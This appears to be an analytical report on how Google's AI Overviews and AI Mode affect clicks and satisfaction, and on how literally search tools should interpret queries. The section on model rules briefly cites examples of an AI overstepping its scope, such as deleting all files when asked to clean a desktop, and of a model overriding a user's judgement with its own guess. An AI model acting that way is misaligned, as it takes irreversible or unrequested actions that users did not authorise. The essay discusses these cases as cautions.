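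The effect of AI Overviews on clicks seems to depend heavily on their position. More than 87% of them were at the top of the page, and removing those raised clicks by 88%. Removing AI Overviews from lower down had no measurable effect. However, Google chose the positions, so searches with an AI Overview at the top may have differed in other ways from those with one lower down.

The first ordinary result gained the most when the AI Overview above it disappeared. In the April draft, its clicks per search rose from 0.12 to 0.23. So most of the clicks that AI Overviews took away came from the pages Google had ranked highest.

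Hiding the AI Overview added 0.26 clicks per search for informational queries, which made up 71% of the total, but had no statistically significant effect on navigational or transactional ones. This makes sense because someone who types "haaretz" to read the newspaper still has to click the link. But the navigational and transactional groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also can't identify people who typed an informational query to find a particular page, such as Wallace's essay.

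The 39.8% applies only to searches with an AI Overview, so the effect on a website's total traffic from Google should be smaller. In the April draft, people who saw Google as usual made about 98 searches over the two weeks and clicked on outside websites about 51 times. Hiding AI Overviews added 7.6 clicks from the affected searches, or roughly 15% of the 51. It did not significantly change how often people searched.

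### Did people miss the summaries?

At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good the information was and how easy it was to find. Ratings on all three averaged about 4 out of 5 and were almost identical between people who had seen AI Overviews and those who hadn't. More than 95% in both groups hadn't noticed a change in their search results or weren't sure whether there had been one.

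AI Overviews probably don't matter much to people who don't notice when they disappear, but that doesn't show the feature is useless. Agarwal suggests in Seufert's interview that people pay attention to whatever is at the top of the page. If it's a summary, they read it and stop there, and if it's a link, they open it and are just as happy. He also points out that the survey could have missed small gains in convenience, such as a few seconds saved on a search, because people may not remember them two weeks later.

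Hiding AI Overviews didn't raise satisfaction, which is also evidence that they don't seriously annoy most people. A minority could still be annoyed without changing the average much, particularly if AI Overviews bother them only during the occasional search for a specific page.

The rise in zero-click searches is also ambiguous, because people who don't click may have found what they wanted or given up. Search researchers call the successful case "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a system trained to tell successes from failures using complete search sessions that people had reviewed. It could do this to some extent even for searches without a click, which suggests that companies don't have to count all zero-click searches as successes or all of them as failures.

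Google also defends AI Overviews by saying that the clicks people still make after seeing one are of higher quality. If AI Overviews mainly removed pointless visits, people should be more engaged in the visits that remain. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. Google may mean something else by quality, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't observe.

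### Were earlier studies right about clicks?

Before these experiments, the best-known figures came from the Pew Research Center, which studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the Overview in only 1%. On pages without one, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The 8% is a share of visits, not of users as Fortune (2025) reported, so the share of people who clicked on such a result at least once during the month may be much higher.

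Pew's comparison is correlational, because Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, and those searches differ from the rest. Someone who asks why the sky is blue might open no pages with or without an AI Overview, while someone who types the name of their bank will nearly always open one. Since questions get AI Overviews much more often than names do, some of the gap between 8% and 15% would exist even if AI Overviews had no effect. PPC Land reports that Google made a related objection, complaining of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

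*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) partly addressed this problem using a month of browsing data from a panel of the same size. Its statistical model adjusted for differences between people and for features of a query that make an AI Overview more likely. AI Overviews were still associated with fewer clicks, and people were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing one. But the model couldn't adjust for whether someone wanted to open a page in the first place, because browsing data don't record that.

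A simple comparison of searches with and without AI Overviews would have been almost right for the sample in Agarwal and Sen's April draft. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an AI Overview led to an average of 0.38 clicks and searches without one led to 0.63, a gap of 0.25. Hiding the AI Overviews raised the first figure to 0.61, so the AI Overviews caused nearly all of the gap. Pew collected its data in a different year and measured clicks differently, so its data might not be equally reliable, but Agarwal and Sen's result does weaken Google's objection.

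The two studies' results on citations are fairly close, though they also appear to conflict. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews received about 8% of clicks. Pew's figure is 1%, but that is a share of visits, most of which ended without any click. If people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a cited source in another 1%, about one click in nine went to a cited source. Both studies suggest that people seldom use the citations to check an answer.

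*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) covers many more people, but with less control over what they saw. It compares visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the matching articles in other languages, where AI Overviews presumably had no effect yet. If an English article lost 12% of its visits while the other versions lost 4%, for example, this method would attribute the extra 8 percentage points to AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues report that the study estimated a loss of about 15%.

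This estimate could be too high if something else drew English speakers away from Wikipedia at the same time, such as a faster move to chatbots. It could also be too low for searches that showed an AI Overview, because AI Overviews launched in the United States and the traffic data include readers in other countries and people who came from other search engines.

Fewer visits can hurt a website even when its readers are satisfied. Xu and colleagues found display adverts on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited, and those pages earn money from visitors. Agarwal and Sen add that visits help publishers turn occasional readers into subscribers and learn what they like to read, benefits that a payment for each citation wouldn't replace. The UK's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews, but a publisher that opts out still loses visits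 if Google answers the query from someone else's page.

### What happened when AI Mode was the only option

The third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment got AI Mode for every search, and many of them quit before the two weeks were over. Some uninstalled the extension, even though this meant losing their bonus payment. Others installed tools that add a short code to Google's web address to make it show a plain list of links. The researchers counted people as having left the first time they did this. Dropout rates in the other two groups were much lower and similar to each other.

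Agarwal and Sen expected this and treat the AI Mode results as exploratory. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the comparison is no longer fair if people leave one group because they disliked what they got.

People who stayed in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, so the true difference may be larger. For example, someone who asked AI Mode three separate questions and opened one page for each would count as making three clicks on one search.

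AI Mode users also rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale than people using Google as usual, the quality of the information 1.15 points lower, and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left, so the average for the whole group would have been worse. These gaps also show that the survey could detect a big change in people's experience, which makes finding no difference for AI Overviews more convincing.

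A second field experiment, by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues, reached similar conclusions in August 2026. The 1,100 participants used Google in their everyday browsing. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, reports that removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to a click on an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, while giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. The AI Mode period lasted a week, according to Dobler (2026), in *Studie*.

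People who had only AI Mode trusted the information on Google less, found the service less satisfying and less useful, and felt less in control of their searches. Their complaints included too few or too similar sources and difficulty reaching specific websites. The difficulty reaching websites is the clearest sign in either experiment that a conversational interface hinders people who want a particular source.

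Some of them took those searches elsewhere, and the use of competing search engines (Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) rose by 11.2 percentage points. People with AI Mode also had fewer search sessions but spent longer on each one. They may have been more interested in the answers or had more trouble getting what they wanted. Their lower satisfaction makes the second explanation more plausible.

AI Mode didn't lead people to phrase more of their queries as questions. Google says people write longer queries there, but this may be because they choose AI Mode for searches that already need a long question. If so, giving it to everyone wouldn't make all their searches suited to a conversation.

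Both experiments gave people AI Mode for every search, including ones where they would never have chosen it. The low ratings are therefore good evidence against replacing the results page entirely, but they don't show that people dislike AI Mode when they open it themselves.

### Is chat worse for every kind of search?

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, found that chat did not work worst for people who knew exactly what they were looking for. They had people search a catalogue of several thousand live events and paid them based on how they did. Some used filters for event details, some used a chat interface that could draw only on events in the catalogue, and some had both.

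People with only the chat did worst with each of three OpenAI models. Most of the difference came from people exploring without a definite plan. Chat did much less harm to people searching for a specific artist, venue or sports team. The explorers often asked for types of event that weren't in the catalogue, and their searches were too narrow.

Unlike an empty chat box, a set of filters shows people what is available. Someone who can see that the catalogue has twelve jazz concerts and no opera won't waste time asking for opera. A ranked list of web links can similarly show searchers what kinds of page exist before they decide what to ask for.

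The result also suggests that a chat tool can handle a request for a specific item well if it searches a catalogue and returns items from it. AI Mode searches the whole web and returns a written answer, a much less direct way to reach a page. The difficulty Wang's participants had with specific websites may therefore come more from how AI Mode presents its results than from conversation itself. Allu and Kagan conclude that AI works best alongside existing search tools.

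### What people complain about

The experiments measure how strongly people react on average, but smaller studies give a better idea of what bothers them. For *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit and colleagues (2025) ran a usability study in which 21 people compared answer engines such as Perplexity with traditional search. Some of the questions came from the participants' own fields of expertise, where they could judge the answers properly.

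From these sessions, the researchers identified 16 limitations of answer engines. Participants objected to answers that sounded too confident, left out detail or gave only one side of a debate. They also found that some citations were missing or didn't support the text, and they disliked having no say in which sources the engine used. Many of these complaints are about control and checking, like those of the people who had only AI Mode. A study with 21 people can't show how common each complaint is, and experts are probably more likely than most people to notice missing detail.

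Google ran into a simpler problem with Ask Photos, a Gemini-based version of the search in its photo storage app. It was meant for questions the older search couldn't handle, such as what someone ate at a particular hotel, but it did worse on simple queries like "beach". Someone who types that wants to see their beach photos quickly, without a conversation.

Ask Photos is a helpful case because Google changed it after complaints. Google paused the rollout in June 2025, and a manager on the product acknowledged problems with its speed, quality and design. Later that month, Google resumed the rollout with a version that used classic search for simple queries and kept Gemini for harder ones. In March 2026, it added a toggle that lets people go back to classic search.

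Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into the search bars of Instagram, WhatsApp and its other apps in April 2024. People who search in WhatsApp are usually looking for a contact or an old message. Many users complained that they couldn't remove the assistant. When the BBC asked about this in April 2025, WhatsApp called the feature optional, although people could ignore it but not switch it off. Public complaints are poor evidence of what most users think, because they come from the people annoyed enough to make them. But they show that some people object to an assistant even when the ordinary search is still there.

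### What usage can show about preference

Google reports a billion monthly users for AI Mode, but that count includes people who hardly use it. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the people who saw Google as usual made about 98 searches in two weeks, or roughly 200 a month. Someone searching at that rate could use AI Mode once, use the list of links for the other 199 searches and still count as a monthly user. The figure is therefore compatible with most people preferring links for most searches.

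Growth in AI Mode queries is more informative, because it reflects how often people use the feature as well as how many have tried it. But follow-up questions add to the total, and some may be attempts to correct an answer based on a misreading of the first question. Google has also made it easier to move from search results into AI Mode, as Chow reports in *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users* (2026). The growth could therefore come from easier access, from people liking the feature, or from both.

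Preferences are especially hard to infer from how many people keep a default setting. Suppose a search engine shows a summary to 1,000 people and lets them switch it off, and 50 do. The company can reasonably conclude that those 50 dislike the summary enough to act, but the other 950 include people who like it, don't care, or never found the setting. Now suppose the summary is off by default and 300 of the same people switch it on. The company has learned that about 300 people want the summary, yet under the first default it could have claimed that 950 did.

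People's actions are better evidence of their preferences when they take some effort. Those in the AI Mode group who installed a second browser extension to escape it did so by choice, and those who uninstalled the first one gave up money. Both actions are much stronger evidence of dislike than a low rating. By the same reasoning, opening AI Mode directly is better evidence that someone prefers it than continuing there from an AI Overview.

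Habits could also change these results. In Seufert's interview, Sen suggests that people may learn to scroll past AI Overviews, which would bring some clicks back to websites. He also thinks Google search could plausibly come to look more like AI Mode, which would reduce clicks further. Two weeks is too short to tell which effect will be larger. It may also be too short to judge AI Mode itself, since people often dislike a new interface at first and some of the group might have grown used to it with more time.

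In November 2026, Google said that people want "AI and the web". The experiments are consistent with this, but they support keeping the web more strongly than adding AI. People with ordinary search were equally satisfied with or without AI Overviews, while people with only AI Mode were not satisfied. In Allu and Kagan's study, people with both chat and filters did better than people with chat alone.

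A search company could test this more directly by putting equally accessible buttons for an answer and for links side by side, and recording which one people chose for each search. It could also randomly vary which button appears first and see how many people switch. Google has enough users to run this test on both common types of query and rarer ones, such as searches for a particular page.

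## Should a search tool take a request literally or interpret it?

Separate buttons for links and answers would let people choose which kind of result they want, but a search engine would still have to work out what their words mean. A tool that takes a request literally does only what the request says, while one that interprets it acts on what it infers the person is trying to achieve. No search tool is wholly literal, so designers have to decide which parts of a request the tool should interpret and which it should leave to the person.

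### The argument over exact words

Search engines were changing people's queries long before they used language models to write answers. On an old help page quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google explained that a search for "child care" also found pages with "childcare", and that "ca history" found pages about California history. Google admitted that its search sometimes "helps out a little too much" with synonyms. People could type a plus sign before a word to get an exact match.

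The plus sign was an early override, a control that lets someone reject the system's reading of a query. Google removed it in 2011. In *Search using your terms, verbatim*, Anderson (2011) explained for Google that people had typed it in less than half a percent of searches and had used it incorrectly two-thirds of the time, which means people used it correctly in fewer than one in 600 searches. Google told people to put double quotation marks around the word instead.

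Many users complained, and Matt Cutts, a senior Google engineer, said he would look into it, according to eWeek's *Google Verbatim Search Aims for Precise Results*. A couple of weeks after removing the plus sign, Google introduced an option called Verbatim. It turned off several things that Google normally did to a query:

- correcting the spelling, such as "vynal" to "vinyl"
- adding synonyms and similar terms, so that "automotive" matched "car" and "flower shops" matched "floral delivery"
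- matching other forms of a word, such as "running" for "run"
- treating some words as optional, such as "circa" in "the scarecrow circa 1963"
- personalising the results, for example with the sites someone had visited before

Even Verbatim wasn't completely literal. If thousands of pages contain the misspelling "carosel", Google still has to choose which one to show first, and the query doesn't specify an order.

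Google's figures are a good reason to correct spelling by default, since hardly anyone asked for exact matching and most of those who did got the symbol wrong. But low use doesn't show that an override is worthless. Someone researching the history of a misspelling may need it only a few times a year, but when they do, corrected results are useless to them. The complaints also led to a better default, because Google said it would adjust when its normal search broadened a query.

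The replacement took more effort than the plus sign. People had to run a search first and then find the option in a menu, as Search Engine Land's *Responding To Complaints, Google Adds Verbatim Search Results* pointed out. It also let people control only how Google matched their words. In 2011 there was not much else to control, because Google would return a list of links either way.

### Meaning, purpose and form

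Someone might type "why most publshed research findings are false pdf" into a search tool. John Ioannidis published a well-known paper with nearly that title in 2005. The tool can interpret three things in the query.

A search tool can interpret the meaning of the words in a request, the purpose behind it and the form of response the person wants. In this query, "publshed" is a typing error, and the words before "pdf" are a title. The person could want the paper to cite it, check a quotation or win an argument. The word "pdf" makes it clear that they want a file.

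A search tool can interpret a misspelled word fairly freely, because the person almost certainly had one word in mind and the tool may be better at spelling it. It can also show the correction with a link to undo it, so the person can reverse a mistake with one click. Someone who misspells "published" and gets results for the correct spelling still gets what they asked for.

A search tool doesn't know better than the person whether they want to read a paper or hear about it. If it returns a summary instead of the file, the model reads the paper and picks out what matters, rather than leaving the person to judge the argument themselves.

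A more practical reason to follow the requested form is that it usually works whatever the searcher's purpose. A student who has to cite the paper, a statistician checking a quoted sentence and a teacher printing copies all need the same file, and the tool doesn't have to know which of them is searching. Returning a summary instead relies on a guess about the purpose, and a summary wouldn't meet any of these three needs.

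So there is a decent case for interpreting meaning freely while treating form as the user's to set. But it has some problems.

The biggest limitation is that people often don't say what form of result they want. Without "pdf", the query could come from someone who wants the paper or from someone who wants to know why so many findings are false. The tool then has to choose the form itself, whether it returns a list of links or a summary. The rule therefore applies only when someone has asked for a particular form, whether with a word like "pdf", "form" or "official site" or by pressing a button for links.

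People who use a search engine have usually expected links, and that expectation might help establish what they are asking for. But a company can change what people expect. If Google shows summaries for long enough, people will come to expect them, and Google could then cite that expectation as a reason to show more. It would be rather weak evidence of what people are asking for, because Google created it.

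Another problem is that meaning and form aren't fully separate. Whether a tool interprets "why most published research findings are false" as a title or a question largely determines the form of the result. A tool with complete freedom over meaning could therefore choose the form too, by reading every title as a question. It shouldn't have that freedom when two plausible readings lead to different kinds of result.

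People can also ask for something that doesn't serve their purpose. Suppose someone requests the PDF of a medical study that the journal has since retracted. A purely literal tool would return only the file. The tool can instead return the file with a note about the retraction, since the person's purpose is a good reason to add to a result but a much weaker reason to replace it.

Additions also have a drawback, because they take up space. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews measurably reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page. An addition placed above what someone requested can work much like a replacement, so unless it is a warning, it should probably go underneath.

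### What the rules for models say about intent

AI companies now publish rules for how their models should interpret requests. The two best-known sets apply to general assistants rather than search engines, and both rule out purely literal readings.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want big changes to its content, so making them would be too liberal.

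In the first example, the person asks for one word and Claude gives a list. This is a minor exception to letting users set the form, because the list contains what the person asked for, and anyone who wanted a single word can take the first. The rewritten essay is worse because it replaces the writer's own content. In search, a link to a paper with a short description underneath is like the list of words, and a summary instead of the paper is closer to the rewritten essay.

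Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider the goal behind a request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. The note about a retracted study likewise points out a problem the user didn't ask about.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models must do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive. The new version has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes this faithfulness as understanding what people want rather than following instructions word for word.

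The Spec also warns against interpreting requests too freely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which would replace the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the person will decide as a decision they have already made.

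A search tool may predict, perhaps correctly, that someone who opens a 20-page paper will give up and look for a summary, but that person hasn't yet decided to skip the paper.

Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the different possibilities if it can and ask for clarification as needed. It should also use earlier conversations as evidence of what someone wants, without letting them override the details of the current request. So if someone asks ten questions in a row and then requests a PDF, the model should provide one.

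OpenAI also has rules about scope, meaning how far a model may go in carrying out a task. An early edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and a model that deletes all the files. Deleting files is one way to clean up a desktop, but it goes much further than the user meant. An unwanted summary does far less harm because it deletes nothing. The rules on scope will matter more for search tools that can also book a table or buy something.

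Neither document guarantees good behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This would be a problem in search too, where the difficult cases are two-word queries with two reasonable readings and no context to help choose between them.

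### What Google tells its raters

Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) are instructions for the people it pays to judge samples of search results. These raters have to work out what a query means before they judge a result. If the query has several meanings, they consider which one most people intend and which are less likely.

The guidelines then sort queries by intent. Know, Do and Website queries closely match Broder's informational, transactional and navigational types. Google adds Visit-in-Person queries, for people who want somewhere to go, such as a nearby café. It also adds a subset of Know queries called Know Simple, for questions with a short, definite answer.

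A query can have more than one of these intents. The Website category matters most here because it covers much of source-seeking search and because raters should give their top rating to the page the person asked for. None of the five verbs in Google's account of AI Mode corresponds to this category.

Google's systems don't necessarily follow the guidelines. In May 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported a reminder from Google's John Mueller that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". But they do show what Google counts as a good result when it asks people to check. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* describes a minor update that added those examples, so raters now apply these ideas to written answers as well as links.

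### Can a company turn an assistant back into a tool?

A company that builds a search product on an assistant model may not want the model to act as an assistant, and the published rules generally allow the company to narrow the model's role.

OpenAI sets the outer limits in its Model Spec, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, so a developer could tell GPT to return five links for every query and write nothing else.

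Anthropic similarly lets operators, the companies that build products on Claude, restrict it to particular tasks. Claude should still tell users when it can't help with something, so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* for its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built only for search might be one of those.

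But permission doesn't ensure that the model will comply. In tests by Hwang and colleagues and by Amani and colleagues, new instructions sometimes changed a model's behaviour only slightly. OpenAI's updated Spec calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", but renaming the model won't remove a persona that comes from training.

A more reliable method is to limit what the model can put on the screen. The model could choose page numbers from an index, and ordinary software could display the titles and addresses of those pages. The model could still choose the wrong pages, but it could not add a greeting or a summary.

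A search tool's developer can also narrow the assistant's role, because OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. The developer could require a written answer to every query, even from people who asked for links. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this ranking partly on grounds of human autonomy, arguing that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. That is a reasonable argument against OpenAI overruling people, but it does much less to protect searchers from the company that runs the search tool. The principle that users set the form of the response therefore depends on that company adopting it.

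### Should search behave like an expert?

People were arguing about how much a search tool should do for them well before any company wrote rules for a chatbot.

In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), four researchers at Google, argued that search tools should give answers rather than references. Someone who needs information would ideally ask an expert, they wrote, but a search engine user has to open the pages, find the relevant parts and combine them. Language models could write an answer directly, but the models of the time were "dilettantes" that produced false information and couldn't cite supporting documents. The researchers proposed training a single model on the contents of documents and their identifiers, so that it could answer like an expert and cite its evidence.

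The best argument for interpreting a request is that people usually read several documents only because they need an answer. This argument is especially persuasive when the person searching doesn't know the technical terms or can't tell a good source from a bad one.

But the proposal doesn't settle what form a result should take. The same model was supposed to handle several tasks, including retrieving documents, answering questions and summarising, so the task has to be specified each time. If the system chooses for the user, the original problem comes back.

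*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) argues that looking for information involves more than getting an answer. People also browse to find out what exists, change their minds about what they need, and learn which sources to trust. In their view, a tool that goes straight from question to answer takes away the chance to do these things. It also hides where the information came from, and a fluent answer can make a disputed subject look settled. Their later paper, *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), develops the argument. It treats the web as an ecosystem that machine-written text can pollute, and urges researchers to start from what people and societies need from search instead of what the latest technology can do.

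Shah and Bender disagree with Metzler and colleagues mainly about whether reading the sources is a burden of searching or part of the benefit. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives Metzler and colleagues some support. Even with AI Overviews hidden, more than half of the affected searches led to no outside page, and the rest led to an average of about 1.3 clicks. So people rarely compared several pages within one search. They could still have compared the titles and extracts in the list, or looked at other pages in a later search. An ability that people use only occasionally can still be important, as the argument over the plus sign showed. But Shah and Bender's picture of a searcher weighing sources describes a minority of searches.

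### Direct control, delegation and asking

A 1997 debate split along similar lines, but it was about computers in general. In *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*, Ben Shneiderman argued that people should be able to see what they are working with, act on it directly, get an immediate result and undo mistakes. His research group had built a film finder with sliders for attributes such as year and length, and the display changed as people moved them. Software like this is predictable, and people know they are responsible for what happens.

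Pattie Maes argued that untrained users needed to delegate some of their work to software agents that learned their habits, because computers were giving them far more information and many more tasks than they could manage by hand. She didn't think an agent had to look or talk like a person. She also didn't see agents as a substitute for a good interface, so the two positions are less opposed than the title suggests.

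Maes's point about personality matters for search because users can delegate a task to software that doesn't talk like an assistant. The software can find a paper without calling it a great choice.

Delegation also works best when the person can check the result. It is much easier to check whether a tool found the right paper than whether it explained a medical symptom correctly. But people tend to need the most help with requests whose results they are least able to check.

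Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) offers a third approach, based partly on interviews with librarians. Taylor thought a question develops in four stages. It starts as a vague sense that something is missing, becomes a rambling description, and then turns into a proper question. Finally, the person adjusts the question to what they think the library can provide, and the librarian hears this "compromised" version.

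If Taylor was right, a purely literal reading treats the compromised question as the original need. Librarians ask about five things instead of just guessing the need: the subject, the reason for the request, the person's background, how the question fits the way the library organises its material, and what kind of answer would be acceptable. The subject, the reason and the acceptable answer correspond closely to meaning, purpose and form. Because the person replies, they take part in the interpretation and can reject it.

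Search queries look a lot like compromised questions, which are questions reworded to suit the system, because people learned to write in keywords when search engines handled keywords well. People ask longer questions in AI Mode, which is consistent with this. But each clarifying question from the tool takes the user's time, and most people who type two words don't want to answer a series of questions.

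### A word, a title and a symptom

None of these writers discussed the three requests below, so the table applies their arguments to new cases.

| View | "mercury" | "why most published research findings are false" | "flashes of light and a dark curtain at the side of my vision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzler and colleagues | An account of the likeliest meaning, with sources | A summary with a citation, or the paper if the system treats the request as document retrieval | The likely causes and how urgent they are, with sources |
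| Shah and Bender | Results that cover several meanings | The paper, along with responses to it | Several medical sources to compare |
| Shneiderman | A list with visible filters for each meaning | The paper, in a list the person can scan | Conditions that the person can narrow down |
| Maes | Results that fit the person's earlier searches | The paper, which software finds and opens | An explanation that draws on what the software knows about the person |
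| Taylor | A question about which mercury they mean | The paper | Questions about the symptom, then suitable medical references |

A search tool can't take the query "mercury" literally, because it contains no instruction and could mean a planet, a metal or a Roman god. The tool has to assume something, even if only that the person wants pages about one of these.

Interpretation fails here when the tool settles on one meaning too early. Maes's approach would usually suit a chemist, whose earlier searches point to the metal, but it would give the wrong results when the chemist helps a child with homework about the solar system. A list that covers several meanings is less impressive but works in both cases. Reading the word as a message to an assistant, as Google did with "disregard", is a worse mistake than choosing the wrong planet or metal, because none of the likely searchers wanted a chat.

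Literal reading works best when the query is a paper's title, because matching the exact words finds the exact paper. Almost all of the views in the table also lead to the paper. Even the comparison with an expert supports this, since a professor whose student asks for a paper by title would hand it over or say where to find it. It would be strange for the professor to recite the paper's main points instead.

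A search tool can easily misinterpret this title because it starts with "why", as did many of the queries that produced an AI Overview for Xu and colleagues. Some people who type it do want the explanation. Showing them the paper with a sentence or two of explanation underneath would serve them reasonably well, whereas a summary alone wouldn't serve someone who needs the paper.

But literal reading fails when someone misremembers the title. If a person describes the same paper as "paper saying most scientific studies are wrong", exact matching may never find it, but a language model probably would. This is the best use of free interpretation for source-seeking queries, because the model interprets the description and still returns a paper.

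Literal reading works worst when the query describes a symptom. Flashes of light and a dark curtain across part of the visual field can be signs of a detached retina, in which the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye comes away. Without prompt treatment, it can cause permanent loss of sight. A search for the person's exact words favours pages that also happen to mention a curtain. Someone who has never heard of the condition can't search for it by name, so they need the tool to translate their description into the medical term.

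The searcher's purpose matters here as well. Shah and Bender's case for comparing sources is strong for someone choosing between long-term treatments, but spending an hour comparing sources could seriously harm someone whose retina is detaching. Taylor's questions would take less time, though a tool should still give urgent advice before asking any.

Metzler and colleagues' expert would be the best tool for this person if it interpreted the symptom correctly, but the most dangerous if it was wrong. Migraines can also cause flashing lights, and most of them pass without damage. A system that settled on migraine and reassured the person might delay treatment that could save their sight. The person would be unlikely to notice the mistake, since they searched because they didn't know what the symptom meant.

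The person hasn't asked for any particular form, so the tool can put a sentence above the links. It should say that these symptoms can be signs of a detached retina and need urgent medical attention, and it should link to a health service's page. It doesn't need to express sympathy first or offer a confident diagnosis. If the person had typed "retinal detachment leaflet NHS", the leaflet should come first, because they would have named both the document and its publisher.

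## How can a search tool handle requests it cannot be sure about?

Someone who types "retinal detachment" without adding "leaflet" could want a document or an explanation. A search tool can return links, write an answer or ask which the person wants.

The best choice depends on how likely the person is to want each option and how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. A rule from 1999 combines these two factors.

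### Horvitz's rule for acting on a guess

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the debate between Shneiderman and Maes had pushed designers to choose between direct control and automation when they could combine them. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want their calendar. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or filled in an appointment for them to check.

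Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, so that a program could choose between acting and doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of acting is *p* times the utility of wanted help plus (1 − *p*) times the utility of unwanted help. A similar sum gives the expected utility of doing nothing. The program should act only when *p* is above the threshold at which the two are equal.

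The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it opens one. The calendar gets in the way less on a large screen, so the threshold can be lower there.

Asking usually makes sense when the tool is moderately confident that the user wants help. A needless question tends to bother people less than a needless action, but asking slows down someone who did want help. The tool therefore has two confidence thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting. LookOut let users set both.

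### The same rule in a search box

For search, it is easier to count costs than utilities. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants sources. The other quantities are:

- *a*, the cost of giving an answer to someone who wanted sources
- *b*, the cost of giving links to someone who wanted an answer
- *c*, the cost of asking, whatever the person wanted

Giving people what they wanted causes no loss, so the expected loss is *pa* for an answer and (1 − *p*)*b* for links. An answer is the better guess when *pa* < (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently when *p* < *b*/(*a* + *b*).

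If the person replies and then gets the right thing, asking always results in a loss of *c*. Asking is best only when *c* is less than both *pa* and (1 − *p*)*b*, which means *p* must be between *c*/*a* and 1 − *c*/*b*.

Suppose *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. These numbers are invented, but they fit a conversational interface, where someone who wanted a page may have to start again. The tool should then answer when *p* is below 1/3, ask when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and show links when it is above 1/2.

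| Chance that the person wants sources | Cost of an answer | Cost of links | Cost of asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 | Answer |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | Ask |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1 | Links |

Asking is best in only a sixth of the range, even though the penalty for a question is just half the penalty for the smaller mistake. If the penalty for a question were 1.2 or more, asking would never be the best option.

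Now suppose the company adds an override button that replaces the answer with links in one click, which cuts *a* from 3 to 1. Asking is then never the best choice, because an unwanted answer is no worse than a question. The tool should answer when *p* is below 2/3 and show links when it is above.

This lowers the average inconvenience, but the result is slightly uncomfortable for people seeking sources. Even when *p* is 0.6 and most people want sources, the rule gives everyone an answer because clicking the button is so little trouble, and only the people who want sources have to click it.

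The override also has to be easy to find. If only a quarter of the people who need it use it, and the rest still face the full penalty of 3, the average value of *a* is 2.5. Asking is then worthwhile again when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5. A company that hides the override in a menu shouldn't use it to justify guessing more often.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some people don't notice that a tool has misread their query. Someone who searches for the title of Ioannidis's paper might get a general explanation of unreliable research and never learn that the paper exists. They won't complain or click the override, so a company that estimates *a* from complaints and clicks will set it too low.

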